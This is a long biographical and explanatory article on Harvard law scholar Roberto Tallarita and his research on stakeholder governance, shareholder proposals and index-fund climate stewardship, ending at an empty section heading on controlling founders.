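# Roberto Tallarita, corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School

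## Who is Roberto Tallarita, and how did he get to Harvard?

Roberto Tallarita is an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies corporate governance, the rules and institutions that determine who controls a company and to whom its leaders answer. He trained as a lawyer in Italy and spent more than a decade working on corporate deals in Europe and the United States before becoming a scholar. He has held his present post since 1 July 2023, and older sources describe him as a lecturer. He has mainly studied whether the people who run large companies will look after employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. He has mostly concluded that they will not, often in papers with his senior colleague Lucian Bebchuk. In December 2023 he published an essay on AI companies in the *Harvard Business Review*, and his Harvard Law School faculty page, *Roberto Tallarita*, now lists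 the corporate governance of AI among his research interests, along with corporate political spending and the political preferences of chief executives.

### Rome, New York, Milan

Tallarita took his first law degree at the Sapienza University of Rome. When Harvard Law School announced his appointment, it wrote that he had graduated summa cum laude. Legal 500's *Avv Roberto Tallarita*, a law-directory profile from his years in Milan, lists the honours as magna cum laude and dates the degree to 2003.

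Tallarita studied Roman law both as history and as a working system of private law, as he told Alexander Siegenthaler (2026) in *Faculty Features*, an interview for the *Harvard Business Law Review*. That training still shows in his work. A December 2025 paper on ratification is subtitled "from Justinian to Elon Musk", and a March 2026 paper approaches securities law through Machiavelli.

His first firm, according to his Legal 500 profile, was Gianni, Origoni, Grippo & Partners in Rome. He also worked in New York at Kirkland & Ellis, one of the largest American law firms, in the group that handles corporate work and mergers and acquisitions. Harvard lists his position at Kirkland as associate, the usual title for a lawyer below partner. Legal 500 lists it as "Visiting Foreign Lawyer", which suggests a limited stay.

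He also holds an LL.M. from Harvard, a one-year master's degree that many foreign lawyers take. None of these biographies gives the year of the degree or the dates of the Kirkland job, and Tallarita's own short biography omits the LL.M. He may have earned it early in his career, since foreign lawyers often join a New York firm straight after an American master's. It could also date from between the end of his Milan partnership in 2017 and his first Harvard fellowship in 2018, since Legal 500 lists only his Rome degree when he was already a partner. Directory profiles are often incomplete, though, so its omission of the LL.M. is weak evidence.

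Tallarita's years in Milan are better documented. He helped found the law firm LMS and was a partner there from 2012 to 2017. He sat on its executive committee and directed its continuing legal education. His clients were buying, selling or trying to rescue companies. He worked on leveraged buyouts (purchases of companies largely with borrowed money) across several countries and, under Italian bankruptcy law, on the debts of businesses that could no longer pay them. Lawyers who do this work watch owners, managers and lenders bargain over who gets what. One of his later papers with Bebchuk, from 2020, is about this kind of bargaining and whom corporate leaders bargain for.

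Tallarita thinks practicing law in Milan differed less from practicing in New York than people would expect, because lawyers on large deals have developed a common language over the last few decades and clients are much the same everywhere. Those clients make the same demands, so the lawyers end up working in the same way. He did find the big Italian firms less bureaucratic. An associate there still felt like an independent professional, while one in New York could feel like "just a cog in the machine". The hours were no easier in Milan, where he and his colleagues worked until eight, nine or ten at night, and sometimes until two in the morning.

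In Milan, Tallarita and his colleagues borrowed American deal-making techniques but paid little attention to Delaware case law, because Italian or English law usually governed their contracts. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its courts have produced most of the case law on what directors owe to shareholders.

He left practice largely because he was bored. He told Siegenthaler that the details of each deal changed but the kind of client and the kind of work stayed the same, and after several years he was no longer learning as much as he wanted to. He now thinks of practice as "a parenthesis, a very long temporary job" for someone whose temperament was always more academic. He is looking back after the move worked out, and he acknowledges that it might not have. Academic jobs are scarce, and he made the change later than most people do.

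### The Program on Corporate Governance

Tallarita's first Harvard post was the Terence M. Considine Senior Fellowship in Law and Economics, which he began in 2018. He also became a lecturer on law and associate director of the school's Program on Corporate Governance. While working in these jobs, he studied for the S.J.D., Harvard's research doctorate in law, which he completed in 2023. His dissertation was on the role of institutional investors, such as pension funds and index funds, which hold shares on behalf of many people, in companies' social and environmental policies.

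The Program on Corporate Governance runs the Harvard Forum on Corporate Governance, a widely read website where academics, practising lawyers and investors publish short pieces on the field. It also runs research projects on subjects such as controlling shareholders, hedge fund activism and stakeholder capitalism, and holds events for people from business. Tallarita, Bebchuk and Stephen Davis organised the program's *2019 Corporate Governance Roundtable*, a two-day meeting that March whose many sponsors included BP, Chevron, Goldman Sachs and Microsoft.

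The Program takes no positions of its own, and its advisory board partly reflects this. One member is Theodore Mirvis of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a law firm that has argued against Bebchuk's ideas for years. Mirvis co-wrote a reply to Bebchuk's case for giving shareholders more power.

Bebchuk founded and directs the Program, according to ProMarket's *Lucian Bebchuk*. He studied mathematics and economics in Haifa and law in Tel Aviv, then took doctorates in law and economics at Harvard. He joined the law faculty in 1986, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). The fullest account of his work is Kobi Kastiel's *Lucian Bebchuk and the Study of Corporate Governance* (2021). It is admiring, since Bebchuk supervised Kastiel's doctorate and has written several papers with him, but its facts are easy enough to check. In 2021 SSRN, an online archive of research papers,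 ranked Bebchuk first among corporate law scholars by citations.

Much of that research starts from a suspicion of managers whom nobody can remove. Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell identified six provisions in companies' rules that entrench managers, and showed that companies with more of these provisions tend to have a lower market value. More than 1,200 empirical studies have since used the resulting index. Bebchuk's book with Jesse Fried argues that managers' influence over their own boards distorts executive pay. Throughout this work, Bebchuk asks what the person with power stands to gain from each choice and then looks for rules that would change those incentives, and Tallarita reasons in much the same way.

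Bebchuk also has an unusual habit of writing papers with people at the start of their careers. By Kastiel's count, he had mentored more than forty students and postdoctoral fellows who became full-time academics, and fourteen law professors had written with him before they had teaching posts. Tallarita was still a fellow when Kastiel wrote, so he is not among the fourteen, but his path fits the pattern closely. Not all of the fourteen went on agreeing with Bebchuk. Marcel Kahan, for example, later argued against his view of index funds.

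By the time Harvard appointed Tallarita, he had his own body of work, including two prize-winning papers on investors. Some of his papers are statistical and some are philosophical. For a 2024 article on dual-class shares (in which some shares carry more votes than others, usually so that founders keep control), he surveyed more than three dozen lawyers who take companies public. He told Siegenthaler that he likes the empiricist's habit of asking where the data is, but thinks legal scholars now expect too much of statistics. The effect of a governance rule is hard to measure statistically because companies choose their own governance. If firms with a certain rule do badly, the rule may have hurt them, or firms already in trouble may have adopted it.

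He teaches Corporations, the basic American course on company law, and in spring 2026 he tried out *Cicero for Lawyers*, a one-credit course on the speeches of the Roman orator. He reasons that lawyers of every kind spend their days persuading people, yet law schools pay little attention to how it is done. He had first asked his Corporations students whether they would take such a course, and a surprising number said they might. It consisted of eight 90-minute sessions, with no exam. The course seems to have gone well enough to repeat, since *Cicero* is listed as a reading group for spring 2027.

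### What a board does, and for whom

Almost everything Tallarita writes assumes some basic knowledge of how companies work. A large company has too many shareholders for them to run it themselves, so they elect a board of directors, which has the legal power to manage it. In practice, the board leaves daily management to a chief executive, whom it hires, pays and can dismiss. It keeps the largest decisions for itself, such as whether to sell the business. Employees, customers and neighbours normally have no vote. Directors therefore already tend to favour shareholders, and according to *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, this is likely to continue unless some deeper reform gives other groups seats on the board.

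Directors also owe fiduciary duties. A fiduciary looks after other people's affairs and must put their interests first, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. A director must take proper care over decisions and stay loyal to the company and its shareholders. A director who gets the company to buy their land at twice its value has broken the duty of loyalty. Courts are far more lenient about ordinary business judgement, and rarely punish directors for a decision that turns out badly if they informed themselves and acted in good faith.

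A duty of this kind has little effect unless somebody can enforce it. Shareholders do so mainly through derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. In 2025 Texas began to let companies bar such suits by anyone who holds less than three percent of the shares, which is $3 billion in a company worth $100 billion. Tallarita thinks the threshold would basically kill shareholder lawsuits, and he suspects this is what attracted the few well-known companies that have left Delaware for Texas. The companies say they left because Delaware's courts have become unpredictable. He finds this hard to believe, because Texas has almost no corporate case law to base predictions on. He doubts that many others will follow, but says he might be wrong.

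Directors have power, and shareholders have some means of holding them to account, but people have long disagreed about what that power is for. Tallarita gives the example of a company that must choose between a cheap plant that pollutes and a more expensive one that is cleaner. To use invented figures, suppose the dirty plant costs $100 million, the clean one costs $130 million, and the pollution would do $50 million of damage to the health and livelihoods of people in a nearby town. The clean plant is better for everyone taken together, since an extra $30 million prevents $50 million of harm. But the company would have to pay the extra $30 million to prevent harm that would otherwise fall on the town.

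Under shareholder primacy, corporate leaders should run the company for its shareholders, so they should build the dirty plant if the law allows it, unless the pollution would cost the company more than $30 million in lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Under the rival view, stakeholder governance, they should also weigh the interests of stakeholders (the employees, customers, suppliers and communities the company affects). The town's $50 million then counts in its own right, and a board that gave it full weight would build the clean plant.

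The two views disagree less often than the rhetoric around them implies. When clean production pays for itself, both recommend it. They part only where helping the town leaves shareholders worse off, and it is in those cases that the leniency of the courts becomes important. A board that builds the clean plant can usually defend the decision as good for the company's reputation or its long-run prospects, and no judge is likely to interfere. A board that builds the dirty plant is just as safe from the townspeople, who in their capacity as stakeholders cannot sue it for neglecting them. (They may have a claim under environmental law, but that is a different matter from corporate governance.)

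Tallarita's main objection is that many proposals for stakeholder governance, as he reads them, would let managers consider the town's interests without giving the town any right to insist that they do. This helps the town only if the managers already want to help it. Without evidence that they do, he would impose a duty on them and give somebody the right to enforce it.

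## Why does he doubt that corporate leaders will protect stakeholders?

On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on corporate purpose. In it, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The signatories included the heads of Apple, Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, and their public companies were together worth more than $13 trillion. In 1997 the Roundtable had written that directors owed their "paramount duty" to stockholders. Much of the press believed its 2019 announcement that it was moving away from shareholder primacy.

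In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argued that the statement was mostly for show, and that stakeholder governance would fail even if many of its supporters were sincere. They reasoned that leaders who help stakeholders only when it is profitable are doing what shareholder primacy already requires. To help when it is unprofitable, leaders would have to act against their own interests, and mostly they won't. If the public believes that they will, it may stop asking for laws that would work. Bebchuk and Tallarita want such laws, including labour protections, consumer rules and carbon taxes, and they call themselves friends of stakeholders.

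### Helping when it pays, and when it doesn't

People who tell companies to look after stakeholders can mean two different things. On the instrumental reading, leaders should consider stakeholders because doing so makes money for shareholders in the long run. British company law takes this approach. Since 2006 it has required directors to consider employees, the community and the environment in order to promote the company's success for its shareholders' benefit.

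Bebchuk and Tallarita think this approach is shareholder primacy under a nicer name. Under both, a company should treat employees better if and only if doing so would raise the long-run value of its shares. Even Milton Friedman, the economist best known for opposing corporate social responsibility, accepted that a company might profit from spending money on its local community.

Alex Edmans, a finance scholar, replied that directors may still need the reminder, because effects on stakeholders are often intangible and uncertain. Bebchuk and Tallarita answered that effects on brands and patents are intangible too, and nobody proposes to list those in a statement of purpose. Their answer shows that the reminder is selective, but not that it is useless. They also cite studies suggesting that investors undervalue research, marketing and other intangibles. If directors do the same, reminders might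 help with all intangibles, including effects on stakeholders.

On the pluralistic reading, stakeholders' welfare matters for its own sake, so leaders may help them at shareholders' expense. This is the only reading under which a board should build the clean plant when the dirty one is more profitable. But someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and how much of the shareholders' money a given benefit to the town is worth. Supporters have mostly left both decisions to corporate leaders, so the effects of the pluralistic view depend almost entirely on what leaders choose to do.

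The Roundtable never made clear which of these it meant. Its "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders" sounds pluralistic, but a few days later it explained in a note that companies must consider stakeholders in order to last and to return value to shareholders. Two of its four examples of how companies would honour the commitment were things for the government to do: raise the federal minimum wage and make student aid easier for part-time students to get. It also held that the interests of all stakeholders are inseparable in the long term, which, if true, would mean that companies never face the choice between the two plants.

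### Did the signatories expect to change anything?

Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to the public relations offices of 173 companies whose chief executives had joined the statement and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not, although two of these added that the chief executive had consulted the board or usually did. Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the signatories didn't expect the statement to change much, since the largest decisions normally go to the board and a chief executive planning a real change would have taken it there.

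Only 28 percent of the companies answered, which is a weakness. But a company whose board had voted would have looked good by saying so, and probably few of the companies that didn't answer had held a board vote.

Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, argued in the *Financial Times* that most of the signatories believed they already ran their companies this way and so had no need for board approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita treat this as a concession, and it largely is one. Bolten added that the statement expressed an aspiration to do more, but an aspiration is much less than the Roundtable had advertised.

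Bebchuk and Tallarita also read the signatories' corporate governance guidelines, the documents in which boards set out how they work and often whom they serve. They report in detail on the 20 public companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. Ten of these companies amended their guidelines between the statement and September 2020, but nine of the ten did not change their wording on corporate purpose. S&P Global added a paragraph about stakeholders, but it presented their concerns as a way to advance shareholders' interests. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable at the time, still described its board as overseeing management on behalf of shareholders. Two companies, Cummins and International Paper, had pluralistic-sounding language, but they had adopted it long before the statement.

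Some opponents of the statement thought the Roundtable meant it. When Bebchuk and Tallarita repeated their charge in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2021, Stuttaford (2021) replied in *'Stakeholder Capitalism' a Sham?*, for *National Review Online*, that it was unfortunately no sham and that the Roundtable really had abandoned shareholder primacy. The unchanged guidelines are some evidence against this view.

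The signatories could still have been right that they were already treating stakeholders generously. Finding out requires looking at how leaders behave.

### What leaders bargain for

Bebchuk and Tallarita begin with the incentives of directors and then chief executives, looking at pay, career prospects and the threat of a takeover. They find that both groups have strong reasons to raise the value of the shares and little reason to treat stakeholder welfare as an end in itself. Only shareholders vote for directors, and a chief executive who owns many shares would personally bear part of the cost if the company built a cleaner plant.

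In *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali describe the overwhelming majority of directors as decent, careful people who care about norms and reputation and want to do the right thing. Savitt practises at Wachtell Lipton, a firm that has long argued against Bebchuk, and Kovvali was then at the University of Chicago. Their description is surely true of many directors. But they also write that, in their daily work, they see business leaders forced to concentrate on share prices and quarterly earnings at the expense of the business and of society. This somewhat supports Tallarita's doubts. If decent people already feel forced to focus on share prices, permission to consider employees may not change their decisions much.

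Company sales provide more direct evidence. During the hostile takeovers of the 1980s and 1990s, most American states passed constituency statutes, which let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and others when deciding whether to sell the company. Managers had lobbied for these laws, partly to protect themselves from takeovers. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita used the statutes to test how pluralistic stakeholder governance works in practice. They examined the terms of more than 100 sales to private equity buyers over two decades, all under such statutes. Corporate leaders had negotiated gains for shareholders and themselves but had generally obtained nothing for employees, suppliers, communities or the environment.

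Tallarita (2026), in *Hohfeld in the Boardroom*, concedes that the interests of shareholders and stakeholders might have coincided in these deals, or that leaders might have helped stakeholders in other ways. He doubts both, because the contracts contained almost no protections for stakeholders. Leaders may be less generous during a sale than in an ordinary year, since those about to leave no longer need the staff's goodwill. But they also have less to fear from shareholders, which makes it easier to help employees if they want to.

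The three authors ran a similar test on pandemic deals in *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*. Leaders had just made their public pledges, and many workers were vulnerable. In more than 100 acquisitions worth over $1 billion each, the sellers again negotiated large gains for shareholders and benefits for leaders, but largely failed to secure protection for employees who might lose their jobs.

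Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that anyone could design pay, or rules for electing directors, that would give leaders an incentive to weigh every stakeholder's interests properly, at least without unacceptable drawbacks. Many companies have nevertheless tied part of the chief executive's bonus to ESG (environmental, social and governance) goals. Bebchuk and Tallarita's *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022) examines how companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, did this. The goals usually covered a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups. A bonus for reducing workplace accidents, for example, gives a chief executive no reason to raise wages, and may draw attention away from them. In almost all cases, outsiders could not tell whether the goals were demanding or just a way of paying the chief executive more.

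Tallarita has also studied the political preferences of chief executives. For *The Politics of CEOs* (2019), he, Alma Cohen, Moshe Hazan and David Weiss collected data on the political donations of more than 3,500 people who had led companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies, between 2000 and 2017. The donors substantially favoured Republicans, and companies with a Republican chief executive tended to tell investors less about the company's political spending. Leaders with wide discretion are therefore not a politically neutral group, though their donations don't show how any of them would treat a town or a workforce.

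### Could the promise do harm?

Bebchuk and Tallarita give two reasons for rejecting the argument that stakeholder governance is still worth trying because it has few downsides and might help a little.

One of Tallarita's concerns is that stakeholder governance protects corporate leaders from their own shareholders. A manager who answers to everybody can excuse poor results to one group by pointing to the needs of another. Bebchuk and Tallarita note that advocates have already used stakeholder governance to urge large investors to side with managers against activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press for changes. If weaker oversight makes companies perform worse, employees and customers lose along with the shareholders.

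The other reason is political. Voters may be less willing to accept a carbon tax, which raises energy bills, if they think companies are dealing with the climate on their own. People who spend time and influence on changing corporate purpose also have less of both left to lobby for laws.

Hajin Kim, Joshua Macey and Kristen Underhill tested this claim in a study published in 2025, and Tallarita says they read the hypothesis correctly. They found no economically significant effect in either direction. That is a real setback for the argument, though one study of public support can't settle how legislators and lobbyists react. Kovvali, writing alone in 2023, had raised a different objection, that reformers don't have to choose between changing corporate governance and regulating companies from outside. Tallarita agrees, but he worried that in practice enthusiasm for one would drain support from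 the other. So far he has little evidence that it does.

Savitt and Kovvali accuse Bebchuk of wanting to do nothing. That is wrong, since his article with Tallarita calls for regulation throughout. A better objection is that if the legislature won't act, the realistic alternative to an imperfect reform of companies may be no reform at all. Bebchuk and Tallarita would still have their evidence that corporate leaders don't use the discretion they already have to protect stakeholders, and that evidence seems to be the stronger half of their case.

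Colin Mayer of Oxford, who thinks companies should find profitable solutions to the problems of people and planet, objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita had looked for the most profitable arrangement when they should have looked for the best one for society. They replied that they too want the rules that serve society best, and that they reject stakeholder governance because it would not do that. The reply seems fair. The remaining disagreement is about what leaders will do, and Mayer can't win it by pointing to better goals.

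### A manager who may, and a manager who must

By 2026 Tallarita had come to think that the debate between shareholder primacy and stakeholder governance was badly framed. It has gone on since at least the 1930s without agreement, which he attributes partly to stubborn differences over political economy and partly to a shortage of strong evidence. He also blames the language, because both sides talk about what companies should or must do, often without making clear whether anyone has a legal duty to do it.

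He turned to Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar of the early twentieth century, for more exact language. Hohfeld thought that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, each a relation between two people with respect to one act. If Anna has a right that Ben pay her $100 by Tuesday, then Ben has a duty to Anna to pay it. The right and the duty are the same relation seen from either end, so a duty exists only if someone holds the matching right. If Anna instead has a privilege to walk down the street, Ben has no right to stop her, but he doesn't have to help her.

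Tallarita applies this to the choice between the two plants. In the same invented example, the dirty plant costs $100 million, the clean one costs $130 million, and the pollution would do $50 million of damage to the town.

Suppose first that the manager is allowed to build the clean plant. The shareholders then have no right to stop her, but the residents have no right to make her build it, and she wrongs nobody, in Hohfeld's sense, if she builds the dirty plant instead. The outcome depends on what she wants and how the shareholders respond. They have no duty to accept her decision, and they can vote to replace the directors who allowed it. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere, so neither side does wrong if he eats the salad or they hold on to the dish.

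Now suppose that she must build the clean plant. It matters who holds the matching right. If the residents hold it and can recover their losses in court, the dirty plant costs the company $150 million, and even a manager who cares only about shareholders will build the clean one. But if the residents have only an even chance of winning, the expected cost of the dirty plant falls to $125 million, and it is again the cheaper choice. With these figures, the clean plant makes financial sense only if the residents have a better than 60 percent chance of winning.

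The state could hold the right instead, through a pollution law, and make up for patchy enforcement with larger fines. If regulators catch half of all offenders, any fine above $60 million is enough. Or the shareholders could hold it. Delaware's public benefit corporations, which commit to a social goal as well as profit, come close to this. Only shareholders can sue the directors of such a company for failing to balance the two, so the town would depend on shareholders suing to have their own money spent on cleaner air.

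A duty also has to be specific. A law can require a plant to keep a pollutant below a certain level, but Tallarita thinks a general duty to serve society would be unworkable, because no judge could pick out the one right decision among the thousands a company could make.

Tallarita thinks that a general duty to maximise profit also hardly exists in practice. This is his answer to Einer Elhauge, a Harvard colleague, who warned in a 2021 reply to the article with Bebchuk that such a duty would require leaders to behave like "corporate sociopaths". Delaware courts enforce the duty when a board has decided to sell the company for cash and only has to pick the best offer, or when leaders more or less admit to disregarding shareholders, as the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist did. Otherwise managers have wide discretion.

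On this account, reformers differ most over whether to widen or narrow managers' discretion. Senator Bernie Sanders and the Business Roundtable have both endorsed stakeholder governance, though Sanders wants managers to have less freedom and the Roundtable wants them to have more.

Martin Lipton, a founder of Wachtell Lipton and for decades the best-known defender of boards against shareholders, sides with the Roundtable. In 2016 his firm helped to write the *New Paradigm*, a set of governance principles for a group of chief executives at the World Economic Forum. Under these principles, companies, shareholders and stakeholders should work together for long-term value and resist short-term pressure, and boards should cultivate an ethical culture and avoid pay that encourages undue risk. Tallarita finds nothing in them that gives anyone a right against a manager. To limit shareholder interference,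 Lipton proposed in 1991 that directors serve five-year terms. With five years ahead of it, a board could build either the clean plant or the dirty one without interference.

Tallarita's new scheme also groups him with Grant Hayden and Matthew Bodie, law professors who want employees to elect some of a company's directors. They belong to the stakeholder camp that he and Bebchuk criticised, but employee votes would constrain managers, and Tallarita now thinks the most important question is whether to do that. His article with Bebchuk was discouraging about changing how companies elect directors. *Hohfeld in the Boardroom* leaves more room for such changes, since a power to remove directors, like a right to sue them, gives people outside management some control over what managers do.

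## What has he found about the power of shareholders?

Corporate leaders answer mainly to shareholders, so anyone who wants a company to pollute less could try persuading its shareholders to demand it. Tallarita has studied this approach in several papers since 2022. He finds that investors sometimes press companies on social questions, but he doubts that their pressure can replace regulation. In companies with a controlling founder, shareholders may struggle to protect even their own money.

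### Politics at the annual meeting

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, requires public companies to include these proposals in the papers they send out before the meeting, unless an exclusion applies. Most proposals are recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). A board can therefore lose the vote and change nothing, although the same shareholders will later decide whether the directors keep their seats.

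*Stockholder Politics* (2022) analyses more than 2,900 proposals that shareholders submitted between 2010 and 2021 on social matters such as climate change, employee diversity, animal welfare and corporate political spending. Tallarita argues that a fairly small number of specialists connect investors who want to do some good, or at least to express a view, with campaigners, employees and citizens who want a say in what companies do. The specialists offer the investors information, monitoring and proposals to vote on, and they offer the outsiders a voice inside the company. Older theories held that sponsors either thought better behaviour would make the company more money or were special-interest groups using the process for their own ends, and Tallarita considers these explanations incomplete.

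Fisch and Robertson (2026) later found a similar pattern in *Proxies for Politics*, a study of shareholder proposals asking companies to disclose their political activity. The sponsors included asset managers with an ESG focus, public pension funds, unions, religious investors, foundations and individuals, and many of them sponsored proposals jointly. An intermediary, the Center for Political Accountability, developed a model proposal.

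Support for these causes grew quickly for a while. In 2021 environmental proposals won 40.24 percent of the vote, compared with 35.52 percent for corporate governance proposals. A proposal with 40 percent still fails, but the board learns that a large minority of shareholders is unhappy. Tallarita counts this as a benefit. The specialists watch what managers do and find out what shareholders want, which leaves managers less free to follow their own preferences on social questions.

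He also sees drawbacks. Fund managers vote with other people's money and may not vote as those people would like. And while shareholders broadly agree that more profit is better, they may disagree about how to rank several social aims, so there may be no stable majority for any option. For example, a hypothetical company might have a spare $10 million and three equal blocks of shareholders. The first block would most like to spend the money on cutting emissions, then on wages, then on dividends. The second prefers wages, then dividends, then emissions. The third prefers dividends, then emissions, then wages. Emissions beat wages by two blocks to one, wages beat dividends by the same margin, and so do dividends over emissions. Whatever the company chooses, two-thirds of its shareholders would prefer the same alternative. It's hard to say how much this matters in practice, since shareholders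 usually vote on separate recommendations and the board still makes the decision.

### Will index funds protect the climate?

Whether a proposal passes depends heavily on the managers of index funds, which buy the shares in a market index instead of trying to choose the ones that will do best. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are together the biggest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies.

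Some scholars think these managers will fight climate change for purely financial reasons. Their theory, portfolio primacy, is that an investor who owns the whole market will push companies to cut harms that fall on the rest of its holdings. Such an investor owns both oil companies and the seaside hotels that climate change threatens. If emissions cost the hotels more than they earn the oil companies, the investor gains by getting the oil companies to emit less.

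Madison Condon, a law professor, considered what would happen if BlackRock forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent. She estimated BlackRock's share of the avoided climate damage at $9.7 billion in today's money. If the cut lowered the two companies' share prices by 20 percent, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on them and still come out $3.4 billion ahead.

In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), Tallarita accepts that diversified investors have more reason to act on the climate than undiversified ones, but he thinks the incentive is far too weak. Suppose, to invent an example, that a fund owns 8 percent of every listed company. One of these companies could build a cleaner plant, which would cost it 100, save other listed companies 60 and save everyone else 90. Society would gain 50. The fund would bear 8 percent of the cost (8) and get 8 percent of the other companies'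 savings (4.8). It would lose 3.2, so it has no financial reason to press for the plant.

Portfolio primacy is right that the fund loses less than an investor who holds 8 percent of the plant's owner and nothing else, who would lose 8. But a bigger fund would have no more incentive, since one with 80 percent of every listed company would lose 32. The problem is that the 90 goes to people and businesses outside the stock market.

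Much of the damage from climate change falls outside the stock market. Small farmers grow 90 percent of Nigeria's rice, wheat, cocoa and cotton, and no index fund owns shares in their farms. Index funds also invest disproportionately in rich countries, which are less vulnerable to climate change. Tallarita examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which held $1.4 trillion. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its output, but the companies in these funds earned only 8 percent of their revenues there.

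He estimates that the funds bear less than half of the climate costs they would bear if their investments were spread evenly across the world economy. The exact figure is shaky because it relies on estimates by the economist Richard Tol, who puts the American share of the global cost at 0.6 percent, while a rival study puts it at 11 percent. Tallarita acknowledges that the rival figures would reduce the bias but not remove it.

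The incentive is weaker still because investors discount future gains, marking them down by some percentage for every year they have to wait. If a measure prevented $1 trillion of damage in 2100, a fund that received 1 percent of the benefit would gain $10 billion. At a discount rate of 2 percent, which most experts find acceptable for climate policy, that gain would have been worth about $2.2 billion in 2023. At 7 percent, a typical rate for the stock market, it would have been worth only $55 million. Tallarita admits that nobody knows exactly what rate investors apply to climate projects, but he thinks it is probably closer to 7 percent.

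Even a fund that wanted to act couldn't influence most of the polluters. Public companies account for only about 30 percent of the emissions of the world's 224 major fossil fuel producers, and a government or a large private owner controls many of those companies. Tallarita looked at the 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global index. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders held more than 20 percent of the shares made up 94 percent of the total value. In the United States, by contrast, companies in which no insider held more than 5 percent made up 88 percent of the value. Index funds could therefore put real pressure on Exxon, but not on the state oil companies of the Gulf.

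But the manager of an index fund usually runs many other funds too, and the law requires it to serve the investors in each one. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together advised 298 funds that owned Exxon shares. Tallarita took the 20 index funds with the largest stakes and simulated an emissions cut that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and bring all other companies $1.2 trillion. State Street's S&P 500 fund, worth $411.5 billion, would gain $2.6 billion. Its energy fund, worth $25.3 billion, would lose $4.2 billion, because the losses fall on a few companies while the gains are spread over thousands.

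State Street would lose overall in this simulation, while BlackRock and Vanguard would gain. Tallarita chose funds by the size of their Exxon stakes, which leaves out funds with little invested in oil and probably makes State Street's result look too bad. He also ran a version in which large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones from a milder climate, and most of the 20 funds lost money in that version.

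Condon responds to the problem of conflicting funds by arguing that managers decide centrally how to vote and will do what is best across all their funds. They run little legal risk, because the SEC had brought only one enforcement action over conflicted voting, in 2009. Tallarita thinks customers would be less forgiving than the SEC. If a manager openly made energy companies poorer to help other companies, investors in its energy funds would probably leave.

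In response to a draft of the article, Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote that if governments won't fight climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. There is some early evidence for this. José Azar and colleagues found that higher ownership by the three managers tends to precede lower emissions. Tallarita suggests other explanations, such as that the managers may be anticipating new regulation, trying to please customers who care about the climate, or responding to social pressure. If so, his case against portfolio primacy survives, but index funds may be more useful than his article suggests. In *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, Rose (2024) shares his doubts about the financial argument and questions whether investors would want their index funds to act this way, given the practical obstacles and the other tools investors have.

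### Why support fell after 2021

Support for environmental and social proposals was high in 2021 but had dropped to around 16 percent by 2024, as Tallarita and Kenneth Khoo reported in ProMarket's *How Regulatory Shifts Have Reshaped ESG Voting Patterns* (2025). Khoo, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, has co-written two papers with Tallarita about how rule changes affect investors. In the first, *Expanding Shareholder Voice* (2025), they trace part of the drop to the SEC.

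Companies may normally exclude a shareholder proposal that deals with their "ordinary business". In November 2021 the SEC's staff narrowed this exclusion, so companies could no longer use it to block proposals on certain issues of wide social importance. Sponsors who might once have requested a report on emissions, for example, could now demand a particular target. Khoo and Tallarita call such proposals prescriptive, and used machine learning to identify them. They suggest that the new policy led to more prescriptive proposals, which cost companies more to carry out and generally win fewer votes.

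Average support can fall this way even if no shareholder changes their mind. Suppose that milder proposals always get 35 percent of the vote and prescriptive ones always get 15 percent (both figures are invented). If prescriptive proposals rise from a fifth of all proposals to three-fifths, average support drops from 31 percent to 23 percent.

*Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (2026) finds that the 2021 policy imposed significant economic costs on companies likely to receive climate proposals, which lends some support to the idea that investors had reason to vote no.

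The SEC's policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Its staff withdrew the guidance on 12 February 2025, according to ISS-Corporate's *The New Reality of U.S. Environmental & Social Shareholder Proposals* (2025). Yet *The Evolving Investor Approach to Climate* (Glass Lewis, 2025) reports that support for climate proposals continued to fall, from 22 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025, while support for shareholder proposals as a whole stayed at 23 percent. The comparison is imperfect because sponsors had probably filed many of the 2025 proposals before the guidance changed. Still, investors also seem to have become less willing to support climate proposals in general.

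The SEC has since largely stopped telling companies whether they may exclude a shareholder proposal and now leaves the decision to them (Ballotpedia, 2026). Environmental proposals fell by 47 percent in 2026, according to E&E News' *Shareholder proposals plummet amid Trump-era crackdown* (2026). The specialists whom Tallarita described in 2022 can now offer investors far fewer votes.

### Founders who can't lose a vote

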